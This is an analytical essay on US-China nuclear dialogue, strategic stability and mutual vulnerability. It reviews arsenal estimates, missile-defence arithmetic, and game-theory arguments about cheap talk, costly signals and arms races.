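# US-China dialogue on strategic stability and mutual vulnerability, nuclear and AI

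## What strategic stability and mutual vulnerability mean

Strategic stability, in the usual American sense, is a condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first or by racing to build more. Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which neither side can prevent the other from inflicting unacceptable nuclear damage on it. Both terms recur in talks between the United States and China, which each have nuclear weapons that can reach the other's territory. No treaty between the two countries limits those weapons or artificial intelligence (AI), which both armed forces are adopting. For two decades American and Chinese officials, retired officers and scholars have discussed how to prevent a nuclear war between them, and since 2024 the two governments have discussed AI too.

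George Perkovich, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022) that serious dialogue, if the two countries can sustain it, will stop relations from getting worse, even without formal limits on their competition. Whether he is right matters more now than it did in 2022, because formal restraints have become rarer.

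Formal restraint means agreed limits on weapons or conduct that bind both governments. The United States and Russia had such limits until February 2026, when New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, expired without a replacement. China was never a party to it. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes this agreement as nonbinding, though Peach thinks such agreements can still build trust.

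### The narrow meaning and the broad one

*Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim 2021) collects essays by American and Chinese specialists on the same topics. Li Bin, a Tsinghua University professor who works on nuclear weapons, wrote the Chinese overview and used the traditional two-part definition of strategic stability. Crisis stability exists when neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability exists when neither has an incentive to enlarge its forces for fear that the other might. Li prefers this definition because it is simple and because strategists developed it on worst-case assumptions during the hostile years of the Cold War, so it does not depend on friendly relations.

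Crisis stability and arms-race stability can conflict. Suppose a country fears that a rival could destroy its few missiles on the ground. If it builds more, it has less reason to fire early in a crisis, which improves crisis stability. But the rival sees a larger force and builds more in turn, so arms-race stability gets worse. Much of the argument about China's current buildup involves this tradeoff.

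Many Chinese experts use "strategic stability" in a wider sense. Li describes two schools in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. The holistic school, which he associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats strategic stability as the stability of the whole relationship between nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The reductionist school, which includes Li and military scholars such as Lu Yin, considers only the incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing. The holistic view has wide influence among international relations academics and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionists have a narrower following but often take part in nuclear dialogues. Americans at these dialogues may therefore hear Chinese participants use the term as they do and wrongly conclude that officials in Beijing use it the same way.

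Perkovich complained that neither government had defined strategic stability, and in the Carnegie Endowment paper he offered a broad definition for both to criticise. Under it, the United States would not try to subvert the Chinese government or encourage Taiwan toward independence. China would not physically change who administers any territory, including Taiwan. Navies, coast guards and fishing fleets would follow codes of conduct in disputed waters. If a crisis broke out anyway, both governments would want to settle it without force, and if that failed, neither would think it could use nuclear weapons first and "win". Only this last condition is part of the narrow meaning. Perkovich widened the term because the scenario that worries both militaries is a conventional war that turns nuclear, and a definition limited to nuclear incentives leaves out most of what could lead to one.

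Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who wrote the American overview in Kim's collection, thinks people exaggerate the contrast. He points out that Americans also worry about the risk of war in a changing international system, but don't treat that worry as part of "strategic stability". The existence of a reductionist school in China supports his view. Roberts sees a deeper disagreement over what is causing instability, which shared definitions would not resolve. Chinese experts hold that American actions have undermined stability and Chinese reactions have preserved it, while American experts hold that the relationship used to be stable and Chinese actions are now disturbing it.

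### Retaliation and the attempts to blunt it

Mutual vulnerability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A country can try to escape vulnerability through damage limitation, which means destroying the enemy's weapons before launch or in flight. Li, writing for Brookings, says American efforts include tracking Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, trying to watch mobile missiles on land from space, and building missile defences for the US homeland. The newest of those defences is Golden Dome, a planned system that would include interceptors in orbit. Li cites Guo Xiaobing, another Chinese arms control specialist, who sees it as the first strategic missile defence that the United States has publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors.

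A country can be vulnerable without acknowledging it. In this debate, acknowledgement means a public US statement that the United States is, and will remain, in a relationship of mutual vulnerability with China. American experts disagree about whether to make one. One reason for hesitation is extended deterrence, the US promise to defend allies such as Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary. Those allies might trust that promise less if Washington conceded that China could always strike back.

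A further complication is entanglement, the use of the same satellites, networks or missiles for conventional and nuclear missions, so that an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. China's DF-26 missile, with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres, is an example. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), count about 300 DF-26 launchers and judge that a third of them have a nuclear role. An American commander trying to stop conventional DF-26 strikes on a base or a ship might destroy nuclear-armed missiles by mistake, and officers in Beijing might think an attack on their nuclear deterrent had begun. American experts have long worried about this, but Kim reports that Chinese experts tend to think the uncertainty strengthens deterrence.

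### Promises, signals and channels

China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, a commitment called no first use. The United States has not made this pledge, largely out of concern for the allies it protects. China also describes its nuclear force as the minimum its security requires, a policy known as minimum deterrence. Peach notes that what counts as "enough" is subjective. The Chinese government repeated both positions in a November 2025 white paper.

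American sceptics doubt the pledge because a dishonest state could make it as easily as an honest one. Economists and political scientists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act with drawbacks large enough to deter a state with hostile aims from imitating it. China's old practice of storing its warheads apart from its missiles comes closer to a costly signal than the pledge does, because it would delay a surprise attack, but it is also hard for outsiders to check.

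Governments exchange promises and explanations through channels that diplomats classify by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments. In Track 1.5, experts meet with officials who attend in a private capacity. Track 2 is for non-officials only. Peach describes a five-day Track 2 dialogue on strategic stability held in July 2025 by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Harvard project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The American delegation went on to meetings in Beijing and briefed State Department offices after returning home. Participants in such a dialogue can suggest ideas that no serving official could endorse, but they can't commit a government.

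### The two arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda give the following estimates for January 2026. The Chinese figures for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are sums of their entries for each missile type.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Deployed on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | perhaps 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
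| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 475 |
| Warheads assigned to ICBMs | 800 | 409 |
| Warheads assigned to submarine missiles | 1,895 | 72 |

China does not publish the size of its nuclear stockpile. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 600 warheads in July, but the same two researchers lead both counts, so the agreement between the counts is weak confirmation. American official figures are similar. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the Pentagon's December 2025 report as placing the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, with slower production than in earlier years, and Gebara (2026) testified to Congress in April that China had passed 600.

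China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020, China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields. The Pentagon projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and the Federation of American Scientists finds this increasingly plausible.

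To go from 620 warheads to the projected 1,000 by some point in 2030, China would have to add between 76 and 95 a year. It added an average of about 47 a year between 2019 and January 2026, and Kristensen and Korda record an increase of only 20 during 2025. The researchers assign 150 warheads to China's 320 new silos, so one warhead in each of the other 170 would bring the total to about 790. New submarines or missiles with several warheads apiece could carry the rest. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have little more than a quarter of today's American stockpile.

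The number of American nuclear weapons may also change. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is reassessing how many it needs in a "nuclear strategy review" that replaces a full posture review. With New START gone, no treaty caps that number.

Readiness is changing too, though the evidence for this is weaker. China still keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 34 are deployed, up from 24 a year earlier. Their estimate rests partly on private remarks by US officials about submarine patrols, and they consider it quite uncertain. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos, but there is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. It also believes that China is moving toward launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect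 an incoming attack but before it lands. It says Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Gebara told Congress that this shift and the new weapons will give Chinese leaders new options for nuclear coercion. Zhang reads the buildup as a response to American weapons and defences that threatened China's ability to strike back. Launch on warning is consistent with both accounts, and it doesn't break a no-first-use pledge as long as the warning is correct. Li, in Kim's collection, accepts that quick launch helps stability in principle because it makes missiles harder to destroy. But he objects that it leaves leaders very little time to clear up a false alarm, and he wants China to stay at low alert.

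### An example of retaliation

Li explains in an essay for Brookings that even a modest missile defence alarms Chinese planners because an American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, and a few interceptors might then stop the rest. The arithmetic below illustrates this with hypothetical inputs, which are not estimates of real performance.

If 300 Chinese warheads can reach the United States (the table above would allow 481 on ICBMs and submarines) and an American first strike destroys 90% of them, 30 survive. The United States has 44 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, so it can engage 11. If each interceptor independently has a 56% chance of hitting, four have about a 96% chance of stopping a warhead (1 − 0.44⁴). The defence stops between 10 and 11 warheads on average, and about 19 arrive.

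The result depends heavily on some of the inputs, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Warheads surviving | Warheads engaged | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| 4% survive instead of 10% | 12 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 600 Chinese warheads instead of 300 | 60 | 11 | 49 |
| 120 interceptors instead of 44 | 30 | 30 | 1.1 |

The table does not include the size of the American arsenal. Li makes the same point in Kim's collection, arguing that what matters to China is how many of its missiles the United States can find and how many interceptors it has to stop the rest. This is why Chinese experts react so sharply to sensors and defences, which Americans tend to regard as harmless compared with warheads. If the United States adds four interceptors, China can restore the old result by building about ten more warheads or by raising the share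 that survives from 10% to roughly 10.3%. Where possible, hiding the missiles better is much cheaper than building more. Li thinks that technical means of getting past the defence are also cheaper than extra warheads.

The sum leaves out decoys, which are one such means. A decoy that the defence cannot tell from a warhead uses up four interceptors. The sum also treats the four shots as independent, but a single cause, such as a radar error, could make all four miss. If the shots at a given warhead always succeeded or failed together, four would be no better than one, and about 24 warheads would arrive. The sum could also overstate how many warheads would arrive, because most Chinese warheads are in storage and a surprise attack might leave fewer than 30 ready to fire.

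Calculation can't determine how much damage is "unacceptable". Zhang recalls Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By that standard, 19 is far more than enough. An American president might be deterred by the risk of even one warhead getting through, and 120 interceptors performing exactly as assumed would have only about a one-in-three chance of stopping them all. But a president might also doubt in a crisis that the other side would dare to fire any.

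### What would count as worsening

Perkovich's claim is testable only if "worsening" refers to things that people can observe. Four yardsticks serve the purpose.

The size and readiness of forces come first because they have the clearest baseline. The United States has 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, with some 1,770 deployed, and China has about 620, with perhaps 34 deployed. Growth on either side, or a shift to quicker launch, counts as worsening. Li, writing for Brookings, argues instead that a larger Chinese force generally helps stability because it secures China's ability to retaliate. He may be right about crisis stability, but the buildup still adds weapons and gives the United States a reason to add more, which is the kind of competition that dialogue is supposed to limit.

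Doctrine on first use is another measure of strategic stability. China reaffirmed its no-first-use pledge in November 2025, and the United States has no such pledge. Stability would weaken if China retreated from its pledge or the United States decided to rely more on early nuclear use. Because declarations are easy to make, exercises and deployments deserve at least as much attention as white papers.

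A more immediate measure is the number of dangerous military encounters, such as near-collisions of ships or aircraft and incidents in space that either side could mistake for the start of a war. Participants in the July 2025 dialogue suggested, among other things, managing incidents at sea and in space, according to Peach. Counts of such events depend on what each military chooses to publish, so a low count may not mean that few occurred.

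The last measure is whether channels stay open, especially when the two governments are angry with each other. Meetings offer little protection at those times if they are held only when relations are good.

Better understanding is not on this list because it is a means to these outcomes and can increase without any of them improving. Peach reports that at the July 2025 meeting, Chinese participants explained that people in China now regard the existing arsenal as too small for minimum deterrence. The Americans presumably left with a clearer idea of why China is expanding its arsenal, but the expansion continued.

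## The case that dialogue by itself keeps relations from worsening

Perkovich argues for talking because he sees few alternatives. He doubts that 67 senators, the number a treaty requires, would vote for one with China unless it one-sidedly favoured the United States, and he sees no reason for Beijing to negotiate on that basis. Yet both countries can afford to keep each other vulnerable for the foreseeable future. In the Carnegie Endowment paper he compares them to a quarrelling couple who tried therapy once or twice, disliked it, and have taken turns making excuses ever since. He wants them to live together without violence, though he does not promise they will be happy.

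Perkovich favors talks without preconditions because preconditions produce a deadlock. Each government wants to know the terms of a dialogue before agreeing to it, but can learn them only by talking. Many American officials feel they have offered dialogue and China has rejected it. Perkovich suspects that China's top leaders may never have heard, in concrete terms, what Washington has in mind, partly because American agencies have not agreed on it. Proposing draft definitions would push both bureaucracies to work out what they think.

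People who organise unofficial talks make a similar case from experience. David Santoro heads the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii that ran a long Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons with two Chinese partners. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, says these meetings benefit both countries, though he thinks nobody can establish their effect on policy. He values them mainly as a bridge to official talks, so his claim for unofficial dialogue is weaker than Perkovich's for dialogue in general.

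### What the talks are supposed to do

The first benefit of dialogue that Santoro describes is a clearer understanding of each other's terms. In early rounds, Chinese experts would not say that China was modernising its arsenal to "strengthen deterrence" of the United States, because to them "deterrence" suggested blackmail or coercion. An American could easily have mistaken that refusal for evasion. The participants set the policy questions aside and spent time defining terms. A committee of the US National Academies did the same with Chinese counterparts, and they published a bilingual glossary in 2008. Defining terms ends some disputes that are only about wording, and it exposes agreements in which the two sides understand a word differently.

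How the two sides define strategic stability can also decide whether officials meet at all. In *Talk, Talk, Talk*, Zhu (2024) of the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, says that in 2017 Chinese officers proposed a dialogue on strategic stability covering politics, the economy and technology. The United States wanted a narrower agenda and declined. Zhu concludes that unofficial experts should first agree on a definition, a practical task that the two governments have failed to complete.

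Dialogue also lets Americans clear up misreadings of their nuclear policy. The United States publishes that policy in documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review, which Santoro says Chinese readers, like many others, sometimes misinterpret. Santoro uses this point to answer the complaint that Americans give away more than they receive. Chinese participants could read much of the American material anyway, while Americans have few other ways to learn how Chinese specialists think.

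Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three problems that explanations between rivals might resolve. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, and misperception is a mistaken view of what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. Their examples include the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, where the American and Chinese defence ministers each said that his own side had left the status quo over Taiwan alone and that others were changing it. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, but China treated it as a significant escalation.

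In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of a long rivalry, two governments eventually go back to cooperating after a misreading if both know it happened. If one government doesn't know what the other thought it saw, it may take the other's reaction for unprovoked hostility, and the two can become stuck in conflict even when misreadings are very rare. Dialogue helps here because an officer who says "we took your exercise as preparation for an attack" tells the other side about a misreading it could not otherwise have known about. His listeners still have to decide whether he means it, since a government can also invent a grievance to gain leverage.

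Regular contact also shows each side the other's internal disagreements, such as the one between China's two schools on strategic stability. Santoro says Chinese officers who deal with nuclear weapons came to some of the meetings. Perkovich would direct American questions to the military and to Xi's own staff, because he thinks Chinese diplomats are poorly connected to military decisions. He expects Chinese leaders to be just as curious about how Republicans and Democrats differ. Zhu adds that reforms and personnel changes in the Chinese military have put newcomers who lack a deep grasp of the concepts in charge of these questions. Unofficial talks would let them learn before they have to negotiate.

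The talks can also give early warning of new grievances. In the early rounds that Santoro describes, Chinese experts objected to American missile defences and advanced conventional weapons. Zhang's 2026 study traces the buildup to much the same worries, so attentive Americans had years of notice. But such warnings help only if they reach people who are able and willing to act on them, and the experts who heard these complaints did not control American missile defence programmes, which continued.

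Over time the meetings also create a circle of people who know each other and can keep working when governments will not. *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes one such group. Since 2018 NTI has run a Track 2 dialogue with two Chinese organisations on nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and attack. The group met in July 2026 at a training centre in Beijing that the two countries built together under a 2011 agreement. Participants agreed that humans must stay involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI, and both delegations held that military strikes on such facilities should always be off limits.

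NTI's example supports part of the case, because experts can evidently still meet and agree in 2026. But neither country wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material, and Santoro himself calls nuclear security less political than other subjects, so agreement there is little evidence that experts could agree on missiles and warheads. He also points out that American and Russian experts had their own network, which neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their governments.

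Perkovich's last reason for talking is that an invitation tests intentions. If the United States makes a fair offer and Chinese leaders will not even explore it, he argues, Americans and their allies can conclude that China does not want stability through diplomacy, and will more easily gather support for countering Chinese power. He applies the same standard to Washington, which would have to convince Beijing that the United States would accept a more equal balance of power than it has so far.

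This test isn't conclusive, because a government with no hostile plans might also refuse. Chinese experts have long argued that secrecy protects a small arsenal, since an attacker who doesn't know how many missiles exist can't be sure of destroying them. Zhu adds that Beijing held back from official talks partly because it was inexperienced and thought equal transparency was unfair to the country with far fewer weapons. Acceptance is ambiguous too. Perkovich acknowledges the fear in Washington and allied capitals that China would use negotiations to buy time while it builds more weapons. The invitation may therefore do more to win over third countries than to reveal what Chinese leaders want.

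### When a change of belief changes a decision

All these mechanisms work by changing what one government believes about the other. Whether this changes the government's actions depends on what it believed before, as a simple game-theory model shows.

Two governments must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build more weapons or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If one builds while the other holds back, the builder gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, though either can catch a hare alone. Neither government wants to build if the other holds back, because 4 is better than 3, so each builds only if it fears ending up with 0.

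Let *p* be the probability that one government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above 2/3.

| Belief that the rival will hold back | Average from holding back | Average from building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Build |
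| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Build |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | Hold back |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | Hold back |

A dialogue that raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the decision. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 improves trust more but doesn't change the decision, because building is still the safer choice. This is one way understanding can improve while both countries carry on as before.

The most favourable reading of Perkovich's claim also comes from the game. He says that dialogue will keep relations from worsening, which is easier than repairing them. If two governments are at 0.7 and a frightening incident would push them to 0.6, a conversation that prevents the fall prevents an arms race. That argument would have been stronger before 2020, when China had not yet started on its new silo fields. Real governments, however, choose how many weapons to build and how fast, and their officials have different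 thresholds, so a modest gain in trust might slow a programme even if it could not stop it.

Nobody can measure these beliefs, and the United States and China may not be playing an assurance game. If either government would rather build alone than see both hold back, it has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Reassuring that government won't stop it from building, because it isn't building out of fear. Perkovich notes that the US Air Force describes its mission in space as superiority or supremacy, and that some Americans advocate nuclear superiority. China can therefore suspect the United States of seeking superiority, and Americans have similar suspicions about China's aims in Asia. Perkovich's case for dialogue works only if both suspicions are largely wrong.

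### Why a promise of restraint may carry no information

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann found a problem with promises of restraint that remains even if the payoffs are those of an assurance game. A government that has decided to build gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival builds, so it will promise restraint to persuade the rival to hold back. A government that intends to hold back makes the same promise. A listener who put the chance of restraint at 0.5 therefore has no reason to change that estimate after hearing it.

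Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this in Barcelona on 252 people, nearly all students. In the main sessions, one player in each pair could send the other a written note stating their intended move. One of the three versions of the game had the same two-thirds threshold as the example above. Across all three, pairs reached the best joint outcome 86% of the time when one player could send a note and 16% of the time when neither could. Most players who received a promise believed it, and most who made one kept it.

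The payoffs in the assurance game explain why players kept their promises. A player who expects the other to believe the promise does best by keeping it, which earns 4 instead of 3. A habit of honesty alone doesn't explain the results. When Charness gave players the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative.

The note had much less effect when senders had to choose their move before writing it. Pairs then reached the best outcome in 38% of rounds, and on the strictest statistical test Charness could not distinguish these sessions from those with no notes. Governments are often in that position, because by the time diplomats discuss a missile programme, the defence ministry may have signed the contracts and begun construction.

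Other experiments are less encouraging. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages, which is closer to diplomacy, and their results support Aumann. According to Charness, their players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. When nobody could communicate, players made it 19% of the time. Charness then used the same payoffs but let only one player send messages, and pairs reached the best outcome in 84% of rounds. He could not say whether the format or the group of subjects explained the difference. Students playing for about ten dollars are also a poor guide to what a defence minister will risk. Still, these experiments refute the view that self-interested promises never affect behaviour.

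*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) offers a theoretical explanation. It starts by showing how governments that don't communicate can end up in an arms race. Suppose that building new weapons costs a government anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that each government knows only its own cost. A government loses 110 if only its rival has the weapons and gains 5 if only it has them. The 5% of possible governments with costs below 5 will build whatever the rival does. A government with a cost of 10 would prefer that nobody built, but a 5% chance of losing 110 is enough to make it build too. That raises the share of builders to about 10%, which leads governments with costs of up to almost 16 to build, and so on. After fourteen steps, every possible government builds, although 95% of them would hold back if they were sure the rival would.

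Talk can break this chain because governments have different reasons for what they say. The most determined builders and the most peaceful governments all call themselves doves, since that gives them the best chance that the rival holds back. Governments in between care most about matching the rival's choice, and they do better by calling themselves hawks. If both sides say they are hawks, both hold back, because a determined builder would have claimed to be a dove. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both build. If both say they are doves, the peaceful governments hold back and only the determined builders build. The peaceful ones accept the risk of facing such a builder because the governments in between have called themselves hawks.

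Baliga and Sjöström prove that this arrangement brings the chance of an arms race close to zero if committed builders are rare enough, but they have to be very rare. With the numbers above, both governments hold back at most about 45% of the time under their equations, compared with never when they cannot talk. If being the only side with weapons is worth 0.1 instead of 5, so that only one government in a thousand is a committed builder, that maximum rises to about 82%. Even then, there is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores whatever the other says.

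In a later essay, *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) argue that dialogue fails when the rival is likely to be a committed builder, because nothing it says can then persuade a nervous government to trust it. The earlier paper gives the example of a 1935 naval accord in which Britain accepted a German fleet limited to 35% of the size of Britain's. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it. His signature was also cheap talk, which is a problem for those who prefer treaties to dialogue, since a written limit does not bind a government that can ignore it without penalty.

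### Replies that go beyond words

Defenders of dialogue can answer Aumann that governments meet more than once. A hostile government gets 4 from building alone and 3 if both hold back, so it gains 1 immediately by cheating. But if the rival then builds in every later round, it gets 2 each time instead of 3. It therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise, as long as it cares about the next round at least half as much as the present one. Zhu relies on something like this argument when he says that the process of dialogue is often more significant than the outcome, and that the two countries should not interrupt it once it begins.

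The calculation assumes that the rival notices the cheating, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that cooperation in repeated games depends on how accurately each side can observe the other. A missile programme takes years, so one "round" may last longer than the officials who made the promise stay in office. Outside analysts, not Chinese participants in a dialogue, drew public attention to the silos in June 2021. Zhu also does not expect the two governments to open a dialogue when tensions are high. If talks take place only when relations are already fairly good, they will seem to calm the relationship even if they contribute nothing.

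Another answer is to exchange information that is hard to fake. Governments can use satellites to check a statement about how many silos a country has dug, but not one about its peaceful intentions. Perkovich would like the two governments to tell each other about their existing and planned nuclear forces in a form that each could at least partly verify without inspectors on the ground. The Chinese military has long feared that this information would help American planners choose targets. Perkovich thinks a larger arsenal should ease that fear. If he is right, the buildup that alarms Washington could also make China more willing to disclose information about its forces.

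The most developed reply is the theory of costly signals. The political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he applies the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. Both governments face a small test before the main decision, and each watches what the other does. The test has to matter enough that a hostile government won't pass it just to cheat later, but not so much that an honest government won't dare to go first.

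With the payoffs used above, the useful range can be narrow. Suppose a benign government thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival is benign too. If it holds back in a test as important as the main decision, it gets 0.8 on average instead of 2.2, a loss of 1.4. But it has a 20% chance of finding a benign partner and getting 4 instead of 2 in the main round, which is worth 0.4. It will therefore hold back if the test is up to 0.4/1.4, or 29%, as important as the main decision. A hostile government that pretends to be benign loses 1.8 in a full-sized test and could also gain 0.4, so it will pretend only if the test is less than 22% as important. If the test is between 22% and 29% as important as the main decision, a benign government will hold back and a hostile one won't, so each can be identified by what it does.

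| Belief that the rival is benign | Smallest test that exposes a hostile government | Largest test a benign government will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% of the main decision | 29% |
| 0.33 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 200% |

Kydd is optimistic because some range of deeds would work at every level of trust. When trust is at 0.2, talk alone could raise it to 0.5 and still change nothing, while a deed of the right size could fully reveal that a rival is benign. But the range shrinks as trust falls, and in practice neither government knows these numbers.

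Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, mostly American undergraduates. Each player was secretly benign or hostile and played a preliminary round before the main one. The effect ran in the direction Kydd predicted, with benign pairs cooperating most often in the main round when the preliminary stakes were intermediate. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the stakes were very low, so those signals revealed little about whether the sender was benign, and almost 85% when the stakes were highest. But initial trust mattered much more than Kydd had predicted. When players started with only a one-in-three chance that the other was benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs ended up in conflict, even at intermediate stakes.

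A defender of dialogue who answers Aumann by pointing to costly signals accepts that words may not be enough when trust is low. Governments still need to talk to learn which gestures the other side would notice, and to explain their own so that nobody mistakes them for weakness or a trick. Perkovich himself expects that dialogue may lead one side to ask the other for deeds, and he proposes several that he says carry "no security hazard and only slight political risk".

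### The deeds Perkovich proposes

Perkovich would have the United States begin by acknowledging mutual vulnerability, to show goodwill and invite a more positive Chinese response. He would also have each government explain to the other how it supervises sensitive cyber operations, an idea from a 2021 project by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Before an operation, each government would have political authorities, technical specialists, commanders, intelligence officials and lawyers assess it. He offers this as an alternative to a mutual pledge not to conduct cyber operations against nuclear command systems, which many experts want but he considers unrealistic. Both countries use cyber tools to spy on networks that serve conventional and nuclear forces alike, and neither would trust the other's word.

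He suggests that China match the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests that the United States announced in April 2022. He also proposes keep-out zones around high-orbit satellites, some of which detect missile launches or carry nuclear orders. Each country would promise to keep its satellites a minimum distance from the other's, so that neither would mistake a routine manoeuvre for the start of an attack. Finally, he proposes a regional discussion of short- and intermediate-range missiles and the defences against them. This discussion might lead to limits if Chinese officers showed interest.

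The modesty of these steps makes them attractive, but under Kydd's theory it is also a weakness. A step that poses no security risk to an honest government may pose none to a hostile one either, so taking it would reveal nothing about the government's intentions. Outsiders could not easily check a country's account of its cyber oversight. A country that stopped testing anti-satellite missiles could keep those it had already tested, though everyone would benefit from less debris in orbit. Keep-out zones come closest to a test of intentions, because they would barely restrict a country with no plans to attack satellites but would hamper one that wanted to move its own craft into position beforehand. Perkovich expects them to be difficult for that reason, since China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites in high orbits.

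A limit on homeland missile defence would probably be the strongest signal the United States could send Beijing, given how much those defences worry Chinese planners. It is not among Perkovich's low-risk steps. He observes that Washington has never shown interest in significant limits on missile defence and has left China with the impression that the United States aims to stay superior.

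## The case for acknowledging mutual vulnerability first

Acknowledging mutual vulnerability would demand less of Washington, at least on paper, than limiting missile defence, and Chinese strategists have told Americans for years that it should come before anything else. Santoro (2022), in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, describes the resulting deadlock. The Chinese want trust before dialogue and regard acknowledgement as the beginning of trust, while the Americans want dialogue first because they expect it to produce trust.

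Santoro edited the volume after a year of workshops with American and allied strategists and one Chinese scholar. He reports that Chinese strategists blame American reluctance to acknowledge mutual vulnerability for China's refusal to open official talks on strategic stability or to say more about its arsenal. Matthew Costlow, an American defence analyst who wrote the chapter against acknowledgement, replies that China's demand is circular. In his view, China will not talk until the United States declares itself vulnerable, but American officials can't know what they would be declaring until China explains what it means by "vulnerable".

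China may not insist on this precondition. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, writes in the same volume that Chinese participants in unofficial meetings, including serving officials, had begun to signal that Beijing was ready for official dialogue, even though Washington had not acknowledged mutual vulnerability. When China suspended official talks in July 2024, it cited US arms sales to Taiwan, according to a translator's note in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. A US statement about nuclear vulnerability would not have resolved that grievance.

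### The fear of "absolute security"

Chinese strategists who accuse the United States of seeking "absolute security" mean that it wants a first-strike capability and missile defences good enough to eliminate China's ability to retaliate. Administrations from Bill Clinton's to Donald Trump's first told Beijing that they did not intend homeland defences to stop large Chinese nuclear strikes. Brad Roberts, who argues for acknowledgement in Santoro's volume, explains that this failed to reassure Beijing because Chinese planners expect to retaliate on a small scale after absorbing an American first strike, and the assurance covered only large strikes.

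Long-range conventional weapons make the problem worse, according to Roberts. An American attack with such weapons might destroy Chinese missiles while killing few people. Chinese leaders worry that Americans would then not believe a threat to kill millions in return.

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert who contributed another chapter, describes a further fear that a secure second strike may deter a massive American attack but leave China with few good replies if the United States uses only one or two nuclear weapons during a war over Taiwan. Chinese military strategists have been interested since the 1980s in forces that could respond at several levels of violence. Zhao thinks an American acknowledgement could make limited nuclear use seem less likely to them and so reduce the urgency of building such forces. He wants to avoid a competition in these forces because it would have no obvious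 stopping point if China sought an answer to every possible American move. That would make it much harder to contain than China's older effort to secure basic retaliation, which can stop once enough weapons would survive an attack.

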